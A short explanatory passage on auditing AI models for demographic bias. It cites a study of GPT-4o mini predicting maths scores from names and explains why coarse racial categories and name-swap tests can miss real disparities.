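Broad racial categories can hide differences between names, just as they hide disagreements between coders. In *Name of Thrones*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to predict students' maths scores from their names alone. For boys, the average predicted score was 87.8 for Chinese names, 85.6 for Indian names, 84.7 for White names, 82.2 for Hispanic names and 79.2 for Thai names. An audit that averaged the three Asian groups with equal weight would report 84.2, almost the same as for White names, and miss the 8.6-point gap between Chinese and Thai names.

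A name-swap experiment can't detect bias that comes through other parts of a résumé. If a model ranks people lower for career breaks, and more women than men take them, its rankings will favour men even if changing the name has no effect. To find this bias, an auditor has to study real applicants, preferably with their self-reported gender and race, and check whether the model passes over people who would have done the job well.
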